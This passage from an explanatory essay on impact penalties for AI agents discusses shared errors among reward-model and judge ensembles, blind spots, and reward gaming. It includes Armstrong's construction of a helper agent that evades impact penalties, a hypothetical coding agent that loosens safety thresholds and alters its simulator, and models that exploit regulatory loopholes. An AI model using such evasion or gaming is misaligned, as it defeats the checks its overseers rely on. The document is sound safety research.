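if the measures have the same offset. The shared part has disappeared from this formula. With four measures, let each measure's own error have a variance of 0.5. The expected disagreement is 0.375 whether the shared error has a variance of 0.5 or 4, but the variance of the mean error is 0.625 in the first case and 4.125 in the second.

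High disagreement can mean that averaging removes more of the error. If the errors had the same total variance of 1 but were all independent, the expected disagreement would double to 0.75 and the variance of the mean error would drop to 0.25. So adding a disagreement term to the penalty penalizes the kind of error that averaging already reduces and does nothing about the common error.

The designer therefore needs an outside check, such as a power measure kept out of the penalty. The check should fail in different ways from the penalty's own measures. For example, a count of the keys missing from the rack would register HELPER, while the four measures of the first robot are all zero.

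Even a good check has its own errors, which are easy to mistake for common error. If the check's error is independent of the others and has variance τ², a designer who treats the check as the truth will overestimate the variance of the mean error by τ². In a simulation with four judges and a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab's estimate rose to 1.63 when τ² was 1. The disagreement between the judges did not reveal the overestimate, because the check's error shifts all of their estimated errors equally.

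Two checks can fix the problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The designer subtracts each check from the mean reading and calculates the covariance of the two differences, so the checks' errors drop out on average. In the same simulation, this gave 0.62 at every level of noise. For an agent, one check might be the key count and the other an inspection by people who haven't seen the count.

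This is hard to do well in practice. Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families as checks and found that the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, which have no correct answer. They also tried to use two checks to guarantee something about the chosen answer on a real maths task. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was no better than the limits of the scoring scale, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

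The held-out measure also has to stay out of the optimization. If the designers retrain the agent every time this measure looks bad and stop when it looks good, they are selecting for agents that it fails to catch. A few rounds of retraining do little damage, but hundreds would in effect make the measure part of the penalty.

### Evidence from reward models and judges

Experiments with language models support the theory on the main points. Averaging helps, but usually less than one would expect from the number of graders, and it does not remove errors that the graders share.

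Two early studies tested ensembles of five reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained the five on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement. The system generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one that the ensemble scored highest. When the training data had no mislabelled examples, using the ensemble improved the final quality by up to about 30% over using one reward model. A fifth member usually added little to the benefit of the first four.

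The choice of rule mattered more when Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the training examples. With the mean, the true quality of the chosen answer eventually fell as the system searched through more answers, but it did not fall when they used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. In a power penalty, the equivalent of the lowest score is the highest reading. The theory can explain why these rules worked here, because models that differ only in their random seed can make different mistakes about noisy examples, and those mistakes show up as disagreement.

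The second study, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), varied how different the five reward models were. In some ensembles, the members shared their *pretraining*, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, and differed only in their later training on preferences. In others, each member was pretrained separately. The models picked summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared each with a summary written without selection. It preferred the selected summary 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that did not. The ensemble with more varied members therefore gave a larger gain, but a single reward model already gave most of the improvement over no selection.

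Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models against the ensembles and found five undesirable patterns that every member rewarded. For example, lists made up about 8% of the answers in an assistant's preference data, but about half of the assistant's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble scored their general quality. When it scored only factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the data the reward models learned from, and that all the members then extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

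A more recent experiment shows that this can happen late in training, after a long period of apparent success. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it according to how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write that this was the only logical conclusion.

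Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because most of the evaluators accepted the same empty reasoning. Giving the evaluator the true answer in a small share of its prompts helped more. Accuracy fell only slightly when 1% of the prompts included the answer, and it stayed stable at 10%.

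Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit of averaging more directly. They tested all 31 possible panels of one to five models drawn from a set of five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and the final comparison used 120 of these problems. The full panel chose a correct solution 10% of the time, compared with about 7% on average for a single reward model. The difference was 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. A perfect judge would have scored about 37%, because the remaining problems had no correct solution among the 32.

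The panel reduced overstated scores more clearly than it improved the choice of answers. An average of several judges' scores can reflect the top-ranked answer's quality more accurately and still rank the wrong answer first. For an impact penalty, this would mean estimating the chosen plan's power more accurately without choosing a much safer plan. However, the experiment was small and the language model solved only about 3% of its attempts, so the results may not apply to more capable systems.

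On this task, taking the lowest of the five scores, penalising disagreement and weighting the scores by their correlations all selected about as many correct answers as the plain mean. This differs from Coste and colleagues' results, probably because their mislabelled data created errors that the ensemble members did not share. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared three of these rules with their own reward model, which merges several specialised parts into one, by training a small language model against each. The merged model generally led to better answers than ensembles of four, whichever rule combined the scores.

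Effective numbers are also low. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three families were worth about 1.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a larger and more varied panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

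Agreement among the nine judges was weak evidence that they were right. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, because two models from the same family were only slightly more alike than two from different families. The three most similar pairs were all of models from different families. Removing one judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases, much as dropping two overlapping power measures lowered the error in the invented example above.

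Kohli also tried to correct for the correlation by weighting the judges. The panel's accuracy on the main task was 72%, compared with about 94% if the judges had been independent. Across four datasets, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent accuracy, even when they could use some of the correct answers to set the weights. Panels of people did better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 for ten people, though Kohli estimated this from pooled labels. All the tasks asked judges to choose between fixed options, and newer models may make less similar mistakes.

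### What carries over to power measures

The formulas for the variance and the effective number apply to any errors with a finite variance, whether they come from a language model or a formula. So does the proof that readings can't reveal a shared error. But the correlations between reward models don't carry over to power measures. Reward models tend to make similar mistakes because they learn from similar text and human judgements, while relative reachability isn't learned. The effective number of 2.18 for nine language models therefore isn't an estimate for four power measures.

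Most power measures also share a world model, so a mistake in that model can make them fail together, as shared training data can. A designer could reduce this problem by using several world models built from different data, just as Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from reward models with separate pretraining.

Averaging repeated estimates of a measure reduces errors in estimation but not errors in the measure's definition. An agent that learns attainable utility by trial and error will get somewhat different values each time, and averaging them reduces that noise. But if none of the auxiliary rewards depends on the cat, every estimate will miss harm to the cat, and the designer needs a measure with a different definition.

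Formulas have an advantage over trained models here because a designer can find some of their faults by reading them. A designer who reads the definition of relative reachability can see that it ignores gains, and can add a measure that counts them before running the agent. Eisenstein and colleagues had to train their models and inspect the results to discover that the whole ensemble gave higher scores to lists. A designer can therefore choose power measures whose known faults differ, instead of hoping that random seeds or different developers will make the faults differ.

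The designer can't easily check the result, because calculating the correlation between the measures' errors requires the true change in power, which has no agreed unit. Researchers could reasonably start with a small grid world, where they could decide exactly which losses and gains of options count, calculate every measure's error for every plan and see how strongly the errors correlate. The answer would depend on their definition of true power, but they could repeat the calculation with several definitions.

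Of these results, the √(2v log K) bound carries over least well, because a power measure's errors may be far from normally distributed. If a reading can't fall below zero, a measure can underestimate a harmless plan's power only slightly, but it can give a reading of zero for a plan with enormous power, so the largest underestimates are possible where they do the most harm.

Suppose a measure is right for 999 plans in a thousand and gives zero for the last one, whose true power is 30. The variance of its error is about 0.9, and putting that into the bound for 1,000 plans gives 3.5. But an agent that compares 1,000 random plans has a 63% chance of finding one that the measure underestimates by 30. If three other measures score that plan correctly, the mean of all four underestimates its power by 7.5, so the penalty is still 22.5λ. If all four give the plan zero, its penalty is zero.

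## When optimisation finds plans that no measure penalises

HELPER, the plan in which the robot builds a second robot, is a *joint blind spot*, meaning a harmful plan for which every measure is zero or nearly zero. As we saw, no rule for combining the measures penalises HELPER, and separate limits don't block it either.

### The smallest penalty on a harmful plan

The appendix of *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* contains a simple way to describe how close a penalty is to having a blind spot. Take every harmful action open to the agent, and let κ (kappa) be the smallest combined penalty on any of them. Let B be the most that any action can earn above the baseline action, which the paper assumes to be harmless. If κ is above zero, the agent never chooses a harmful action as long as

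λ ≥ B/κ

The result holds because a harmful action earns at most B more than the baseline and has a penalty of at least κ, so its advantage after the penalty is at most B − λκ, which is zero or less. In a tie, the agent takes the baseline action.

Suppose the robot uses the mean penalty and HELPER isn't available. GRAB earns 1.9 more than waiting, and the lowest mean reading of any harmful plan is SWAP's 0.208, so a λ of 9.1 is enough to make waiting better than all three harmful plans. A λ of 6.8 would also be enough. The 9.1 figure is higher than necessary because it combines B from GRAB with κ from SWAP, which earns only 1.4.

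If the penalty is the sum of the changes, errors in the measures can reduce κ by up to 2σ, where σ is the sum of the measures' largest possible errors. The factor of 2 is needed because a measure may be wrong in opposite directions about the plan and the baseline. The condition becomes λ ≥ B/(κ − 2σ), with κ calculated from error-free readings. SWAP's four readings add up to 0.833. If each measure can be wrong by 0.05, the λ that guarantees safety rises from 2.3 to 4.4. If each can be wrong by 0.11, 2σ is larger than κ, so no λ is guaranteed to be safe.

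With HELPER available, κ is zero and no finite λ satisfies the condition. The paper proves its result only for κ above zero, but we can work out what happens at zero from the task rewards. If the unpenalised harmful plan earns no more than waiting, the agent has no reason to choose it. If it earns more than every safe plan, no λ can make the agent prefer a safe plan, because the harmful plan scores its full task reward at any λ, while each safe plan scores at most its own task reward, which is smaller.

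When the harmful plan earns something in between, a higher λ can cause the harm. Suppose HELPER earns only 0.8, because building a robot takes time, and limits have already excluded BREAK, SWAP and GRAB. CAREFUL earns 1.0 but includes the two spare keys, so its mean reading is 0.1. The robot chooses CAREFUL while λ is below 2. Above 2, the penalty on the harmless keys makes CAREFUL score lower than HELPER, so the robot chooses HELPER and builds a second robot.

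Adjusting λ automatically would make this worse. A controller that raises λ after each harmful outcome would keep raising it because HELPER would keep causing harm, and the penalty would rule out CAREFUL but never HELPER. The guarantee in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* excludes this case by assuming that every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero.

κ also treats a chipped teacup and a dead cat alike, since both count as harm. The same appendix therefore gives a weaker condition for harms of different sizes. If the penalty is always at least c times the harm, a λ of B/(cε) rules out every action with a harm of ε or more. With B = 1.9 and c = 0.5, ruling out harms of 0.5 takes a λ of 7.6, and ruling out harms of 0.1 takes 38. A designer who mostly fears disasters can accept a blind spot for teacups, but needs to know that nothing larger fits through it.

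### What another measure adds

When the penalty is a sum or a maximum, adding a measure can't lower κ, and it raises κ only if the new measure is above zero for every plan that currently has the lowest penalty. A second empowerment measure with a longer horizon would still give zero for HELPER, so κ would stay at zero however much the measure improved the penalties for other plans. By contrast, a count of the keys missing from the rack gives 1 for HELPER. This makes the mean of the five readings 0.2, and the robot prefers the original CAREFUL once λ is above 4.5.

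The designer now has to consider what the second robot would do instead. It could have the five keys copied and put the originals back, which would fill the rack and return all five readings to zero.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. If a designer forbids an agent's preferred plan but leaves its goal unchanged, the next-best plan is likely to be a similar one that the prohibition doesn't cover, because whatever made the first plan attractive usually makes similar plans attractive too.

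*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical utility company that rewards a coding agent for keeping outages on its power grid low and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both changes once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can usually patch any one failure, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

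How serious this problem is depends on what the unpenalised plans have in common. Suppose the existing measures miss a thousand harmful plans, and each new measure independently penalises half of those that remain. Ten new measures would leave about one plan. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's hope that each added variable makes a high-impact plan much harder to find. But suppose ten of the thousand plans work through something that none of the new measures covers, such as what a second robot can do. Those ten would remain unpenalised even after a hundred new measures, and the agent could carry out any of them.

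In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested larger penalties and repeated patching in simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of these systems on real regulations, leaving out later amendments that had closed loopholes. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write strategies that scored well under the rules. Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes, but its strategies exploited 61% of the gaps that the omitted amendments had closed.

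Liu and colleagues then multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. With larger penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but the share of loopholes it eventually found stayed largely the same. This would make sense if many of the strategies led to no penalised outcome, because a larger multiplier would not affect them. In five longer runs, the researchers' system kept adding rules against the loopholes the model had used, but the model was still finding more after 100 rounds of training. Its later strategies often kept an old mechanism but described it in terms that fitted the new rule.

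The training directly rewarded the search for unblocked strategies, because a strategy that broke an added rule earned nothing and one that beat the previous best score earned a bonus. Language models also acted as the simulator and the judge. Liu and colleagues say that their negative results on defences apply to their own set-up and don't rule out a defence that works. None of their penalties measured power, so the experiment is evidence about patching and penalty strength in general.

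### How power moves into channels that nobody measures

A penalty on some kinds of power can also increase the others. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) contains a model that helps explain why. In the model, the world has L attributes, each with a lowest possible value, and people are better off with more of any of them. A robot keeps changing the world in whatever way raises a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. All the attributes compete for shared resources, so once the resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

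If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have converged.

For example, suppose there are four attributes and 100 units of resources, and utility is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the attributes, so doubling any attribute adds 1 to utility. Each attribute starts at 16, which leaves 36 units unused and gives a utility of 16. The proxy counts only the first two attributes. If the robot begins by spending the unused units on these two, they rise to 34 each and utility rises to 18.2, so a designer who checked at this point would see only improvement. The robot then takes resources from the other two attributes until they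 reach their minimum, say 1. The first two are now at 49 each, and utility has fallen to 11.2, well below where it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out the conditions under which endlessly optimising any incomplete proxy makes utility arbitrarily low. Their result is a precise case of what Yudkowsky called *edge instantiation*, in which the highest-scoring solution often lies at an extreme of what is possible and may look nothing like what the designer had in mind.

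The theorem is about a proxy that the robot maximises, so applying it to a penalty on power takes another step. Suppose a robot can gain power through money, passwords, physical access and the trust of the staff, and the penalty covers only the first three. Acquiring an amount p of any of these takes p²/2 units of effort, and the robot's task needs 12 units of power in any mix of the four. Without a penalty, the mix that takes the least effort is 3 units of each. With a penalty of 12 per unit on the first three, the robot acquires 12 units of trust and none of the others. The penalty leaves the robot's total power unchanged and quadruples its unmeasured power.

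This depends on one kind of power being able to replace another. Suppose instead that each unit of any kind is worth 3 to the robot, whatever else it has. Without a penalty, it again acquires 3 units of each. With a penalty of 3 or more per unit on money, passwords and access, it gives those up but has no reason to acquire more trust. Its total power falls from 12 to 3, even though the penalty doesn't cover trust. A designer therefore has to ask whether the agent could still do the task by other means if it gave up every kind of power the penalty covers.

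One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies resembles an impact penalty. If the robot keeps every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting value, any improvement it makes in the attributes the proxy includes is a real improvement. But to do this, the robot has to take the full state of the world into account, including the attributes the designer left out.

### Can attainable utility detect a channel that nobody listed?

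A defender of attainable utility could reply that this argument applies to lists of assets but not to AUP. Suppose a robot wins the trust of a guard with the keys to a building. The designer never thought of trust, but the guard would now open doors for the robot, so the robot could do better on any auxiliary goal that depends on the rooms behind them. Its attainable utility rises, and AUP penalises it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy doesn't respond to the missing attributes, whereas attainable utility responds to any means that would help with an auxiliary goal.

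This is a good reply, and probably the best reason to include attainable utility in a combined penalty. But it works only if the agent knows what the new means could do for its auxiliary goals. Suppose a robot learns by trial and error that chatting to the guard gets the storeroom opened, which helps it fetch the groceries. The guard would open any door it asked for, but the robot has never asked him to open another, so its estimates for goals in other rooms stay the same. The penalty therefore covers only the small part of its new power that the robot uses.

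A robot that plans with one complete model wouldn't make this mistake, because it would use the same model to find the plan and to predict what else the plan makes possible. The risk is greatest when the agent is better at its task than at estimating how well it could achieve its auxiliary goals. This is plausible when most of its training is on the task.

Discounting creates another gap. With γ = 0.996, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps from now counts for less than 2% of its value. A plan that builds up influence slowly and produces rewards only after those 1,000 steps hardly changes any attainable score.

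Even with perfect estimates, a finite list of goals leaves an agent some freedom to change its plan without changing its scores. Suppose the agent can adjust its plan in 1,000 independent ways, and its attainable score on each of thirty goals changes roughly in proportion to each small adjustment. Keeping all thirty scores constant imposes thirty conditions, so the agent can still combine the adjustments in at least 970 independent ways. Unless the thirty scores fully determine the agent's power, at least one of these combinations increases it without changing any score.

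The geometry of this example also shows how much power the agent could gain. An arrow can represent true power, pointing in the direction of the adjustments that increase it fastest. Part of the arrow lies in directions that change the thirty scores, and the rest is at right angles to those directions. If the scores account for 90% of the variation in power across random adjustments, the remaining part has √0.1, or 32%, of the arrow's length. An agent that moves in the direction of that part gains power at about a third of the maximum rate while every reading stays at zero. So a set of measures that accounts for most of the variation in power across randomly chosen plans may offer weak protection against an agent that optimises. The example assumes that real plans exist in that direction and that the task reward favours them, and either assumption could be false.

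### When nobody can game a proxy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues, examines when a proxy reward is safe to optimise, however hard an agent tries. It calls a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The paper proves that when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two expected rewards is the same for every policy.

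A small example shows why this is so strict. Suppose three plans earn the same task reward. Their true power is 0, 1 and 10, and a measure reads 0, 5 and 6. The measure ranks the plans correctly, so an agent that has to pick one of them can't get a lower reading by choosing a plan with more power. But if the agent may toss a coin between the first plan and the third, the average reading is 3 and the average power is 5, which is a lower reading than the second plan's with five times the power.

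Randomised policies let the agent combine plans in any proportion, so the measure has to rank the plans correctly and also get the sizes of the differences between them right. Skalse and colleagues showed that useful proxies that an agent can't game exist when the set of available policies is finite. This favours designs that restrict the agent to a fixed set of plans and apply every limit to each plan separately.

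Designers sometimes hope a *regulariser* will protect them when the proxy doesn't. A regulariser is an extra term or rule that limits how far training can change an agent's behaviour. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied what such methods can guarantee for language models that learn from an automatic check. They modelled a check that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. They asked whether any correction to the training that used only the answers, the check's verdicts and the training records could always make the accepted wrong answers less likely without making correct ones less likely.

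They proved that no correction can reduce the wrong accepted answers rather than the right ones in every possible case. Suppose one group of accepted answers is right and another is wrong, and then swap which group is right. The check gives the same verdicts, so the correction is the same, but it now reduces the right answers instead of the wrong ones. The result also covers regularisers, because they use only the policy and the check's verdicts, though a regulariser can still help in many cases.

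The same reasoning seems to apply to power measures, since CAREFUL and HELPER have identical readings. A rule could treat HELPER as suspect because it earns so much more, but that rule would discourage the safe plan if the safe plan earned more. Moya and colleagues solve this by having someone check whether some of the accepted answers are correct. For a robot, people might inspect a sample of its zero-penalty plans.

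### Heavy tails

One common regulariser penalises an agent for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between its policy and a base policy, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, even though they are actually no better than it.

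Suppose the base policy has probability q of producing a plan whose score is too high by at least t. A new policy copies the base policy but, with a small probability ε, picks one of those plans. Its average score rises by about εt, and its divergence from the base policy is about ε log(ε/q). If t is one million and ε is 0.001, the average score rises by about 1,000. The divergence is only about 0.02 if q is 1/t², which is a heavy tail, but about 1,000 if q is e^(−t), which is a light tail. An agent can therefore exploit heavy-tailed errors while barely diverging from the base policy, whereas exploiting light-tailed errors increases the divergence by about as much as the score. Kwa and colleagues also examined existing reward models and found errors that looked light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

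This result carries over to impact penalties only in part. A penalty based on absolute changes can't fall below zero, so the score u − λR can't be higher than the task reward u. If the task reward has an upper limit, as Armstrong and Levinstein wanted, the score can't exceed that limit, however badly the measures underestimate a plan's power. The agent then gains nothing extra by choosing the plan whose power they underestimate most.

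The harm can still be heavy-tailed. Suppose an agent has a hundred plans that no measure penalises and that suit its task equally well. Ninety-nine of them bring 1 unit of unwanted power each, and the last brings 10,000. An agent that picks among them at random gains about 101 units on average, nearly all of it from the last plan.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem suggests that patching is hopeless for a sufficiently capable agent. It concerns an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy r̂ that scores only outcomes. To keep its performance at or above a safety threshold V, the proxy has to contain at least this much information about people's true preferences r*:

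I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V‖v)

Here v reflects how well things would turn out if the agent maximised a reward unrelated to what people want. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one with probability v. D grows as v approaches zero, which happens when an agent with an unrelated goal almost always ruins things. The attainability p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. If p is small, most of the good outcomes a designer could describe are impossible, so the designer has to describe about 1/p outcomes.

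With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. The pessimistic conclusion comes from much larger figures. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The proof also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. An extension lets outcomes in the same group share a value but keeps the groups independent. A power measure is useful only if the world is more regular than this, because it relies on the assumption that plans tend to turn out badly when they give an agent a lot of power.

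Another reason the theorem doesn't apply to impact penalties is that its proof requires the proxy not to depend on the environment once we know people's preferences. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing does depend on the environment. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues explain that the world without the agent contains information about what people want, because people have spent a long time arranging it, keep improving it, and evolved preferences that suit it. An agent that stays close to this baseline uses that information without anyone having to write it down. In a joint blind spot, the penalty no longer keeps the agent close to the baseline, so the agent loses this benefit.

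### Why an agent may never choose the blind spot

All these arguments describe what a strong optimiser could do, and a real agent may be much weaker. If one plan in a million is a joint blind spot, an agent that compares a thousand random plans has only a 0.1% chance of finding one. A search that follows small improvements could find one much sooner, but only if the plans along the way also score well.

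The task may also give the agent no reason to choose a harmful plan that the measures miss. For example, taking control of a ministry doesn't help an agent put groceries on the kitchen counter. A harmful plan with a penalty of zero is dangerous only if it also gets more reward than the alternatives, and many ways of gaining power are slow, resource-intensive or irrelevant to the task. This is much less reassuring for open-ended tasks such as making money or doing research, where almost any extra power would help.

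Bounded rewards make such plans even less attractive. Suppose the groceries are worth 1 and a safe plan delivers them with a probability of 0.99. A plan that takes over the street to make sure nothing goes wrong might raise this to 0.999, for a gain of 0.009. Without a penalty, a maximiser would still choose the second plan. But a penalty of 0.01 for the extra time and energy would stop it, and a designer could impose that penalty without understanding what the plan does. If the reward had no upper limit, such a small penalty might make no difference.

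Designers can also make the agent optimise less. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a distribution of plans that the designer considers fairly safe, such as plans people might make. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q. If one plan in a million is a blind spot and q is 1%, the chance of choosing a blind spot is at most one in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are blind spots or why the measures don't penalise them. Over 10,000 independent decisions, though, the chance of choosing at least one blind spot could reach 63%.

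Marklund and colleagues prove a similar but more general result, called Goldilocks' Law. They compare an agent with the best policies anyone could choose without knowing the environment or people's preferences. As long as some of these policies may turn out better than others, there is a proxy, however little information it contains, and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than these policies do on average. The agent reaches this level by staying fairly close to those policies instead of maximising the proxy. The theorem proves only that such a level exists, so a designer would still have to find it without making the agent optimise the proxy too strongly.

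## Helper agents and baselines: failures the measures share

So far, the example has assumed that HELPER leaves every reading at zero. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the twenty billion questions proposal, showed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* how a robot could arrange this on purpose. The robot builds a *helper agent* (called a subagent in the literature), keeps its own measured abilities close to the baseline, and lets the helper pursue the goal without a penalty.

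### How to build a helper without a penalty

Armstrong's example is a grid with a blue button and a red button. The robot gets its task reward when any robot steps on the blue button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary reward, given the first time any robot steps on the red button. A robot that is d steps from the red button therefore has an attainable utility of γ^d. Three parts that fit together into a helper lie next to the robot.

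Suppose the penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline. The robot assembles the helper without its legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever earns the task reward, and attaches the legs last. At every step, the robot could still walk straight to the red button, and the idle helper could neither get there first nor block the way. The robot's attainable utility is the same as if it had waited, so the penalty is zero. From then on the robot does nothing, so the penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing and stays at zero whatever the helper does.

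With a longer list of auxiliary goals, the helper would normally make the robot that built it more capable and so raise the robot's measured power. The robot can prevent this with a conditional instruction. Suppose it could score 10 on some auxiliary goal by waiting, and 14 with the helper's assistance. It programs the helper to hinder it just enough to bring the score back to 10 if it ever pursues that goal. The robot never pursues it, so the helper never has to hinder it. In Armstrong's extreme version, the robot is sealed inside the helper, which is programmed to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

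*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that under the stepwise inaction baseline, a helper agent undermines every impact measure, including world-based ones such as the twenty billion questions.

The published penalties are harder to evade because they also model the robot doing nothing for some time after each choice. The modeled helper keeps working during that time, so the penalty for building it includes the changes it makes. Armstrong found a general way around this only for penalties that model the robot following some policy other than inaction. The helper can then distinguish the modeled case from the real one, in which the robot does nothing, and restrain itself only in the modeled one. If the robot does nothing in both cases, the helper can't tell them apart. Armstrong treats such a penalty as having a plain inaction baseline from the moment the helper exists.

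The penalty's time horizon also matters. Turner and colleagues make the comparison at one fixed step, so a helper that stayed idle until the next step would probably escape the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues use a discounted sum over all later steps. Waiting then reduces the penalty, but it reduces the discounted task reward by the same factor, so the robot gains nothing from the delay.

### Which penalties survive

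With the plain inaction baseline, what the robot gains by using a helper depends partly on whether the measure is indexical (tied to what this particular robot can do), like attainable utility, or world-based, like the air pressure in Dhaka. If a helper changes the air pressure, the reading changes as much as if the robot had done it, so the robot gains nothing.

For an indexical measure, gains and losses behave differently. Armstrong's robot starts eight steps from the red button. If γ is 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.43 there and would be 0.9 one step from the button. If the penalty counts gains and λ is high, the robot has to take a long detour to avoid a short corridor that passes the button. A helper can use the short corridor because, when the helper is one step from the button, its builder is still eight steps away and the builder's attainable utility is still 0.43.

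Armstrong points out that the helper need not be anything we would call an agent. A boulder rolling down the corridor might have the same effect. One could try to include what would happen if the helper turned towards the red button, but it makes little sense to ask what would happen if a boulder decided to turn.

The robot has to give up some control. If the helper obeyed when the robot shouted "go south", the robot's attainable utility would jump to 0.9. The helper isn't completely free either, because the reading would rise if the helper headed for the red button. So a rule against being able to press the button becomes a weaker rule against pressing it. In the household example, the helper could hold the keys to every room as long as it didn't use them for anything on the auxiliary list.

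Penalties on losses are more reliable, because the robot and helper together can do anything the robot can do alone. A limit on the robot's loss therefore also limits the pair's. If the baseline is eight reachable states, and the robot alone can now reach six while the pair can reach seven, the robot's loss is two and the pair's is one. But the pair can gain more than the robot does, so a limit on the robot's gain doesn't limit the pair's. If the robot can still reach eight states but the pair can reach sixteen, the robot's gain is zero and the pair's is eight.

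Armstrong's results come to this:

| Kind of penalty | Example | Stepwise inaction baseline | Plain inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-based | Twenty billion questions | Neutralised | Survives |
| Indexical, counts losses | Relative reachability | Neutralised | Survives |
| Indexical, counts gains | The gains half of attainable utility | Neutralised | Mostly neutralised |

The stepwise column is too pessimistic for penalties that imagine inaction far enough ahead, since those behave more like the last column.

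Attainable utility preservation counts changes in both directions, so a helper has to keep its builder from looking either stronger or weaker. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card. He thinks the result is a bigger problem for attainable utility than for relative reachability (RR), because attainable utility was meant to limit an agent's power.

The weakest part of the argument is the construction of the helper. Building a helper uses up materials, which changes what the robot could attain, and the helper would have to compensate for this on every auxiliary goal at once. Armstrong has no proof that a robot could always manage it. He replies that he found ways to do it in simple cases, and that a more intelligent agent would have many more actions to choose from. The agent also wouldn't need a penalty of zero, only a lower penalty than its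 other useful plans.

A ban on building robots wouldn't be enough, because an agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's grid, a robot that disables its ability to turn while walking can go down the short corridor itself, because it can no longer turn towards the red button.

Krakovna proposed penalising the construction of a helper directly, with an auxiliary reward for reaching any state except the one before the helper existed. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objected that this requires a general definition of a helper, which he suspects is impossible. He added that the penalty for building the helper would also have to exceed the penalty for not building it. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognise the starting state, and that she aimed to show that building a helper does incur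 a penalty.

### What a helper does to a combined penalty

Armstrong considered each penalty separately, so applying his results to a combination is an inference. Attainable utility is supposed to penalise growth, but a helper lets the robot evade that penalty. RR still works when there is a helper, but its usual form doesn't penalise growth. Therefore a penalty that includes both, like either one alone, doesn't penalise a robot whose helper becomes powerful without destroying anything. Empowerment is also indexical, so its response to gains should fail in the same way as attainable utility's.

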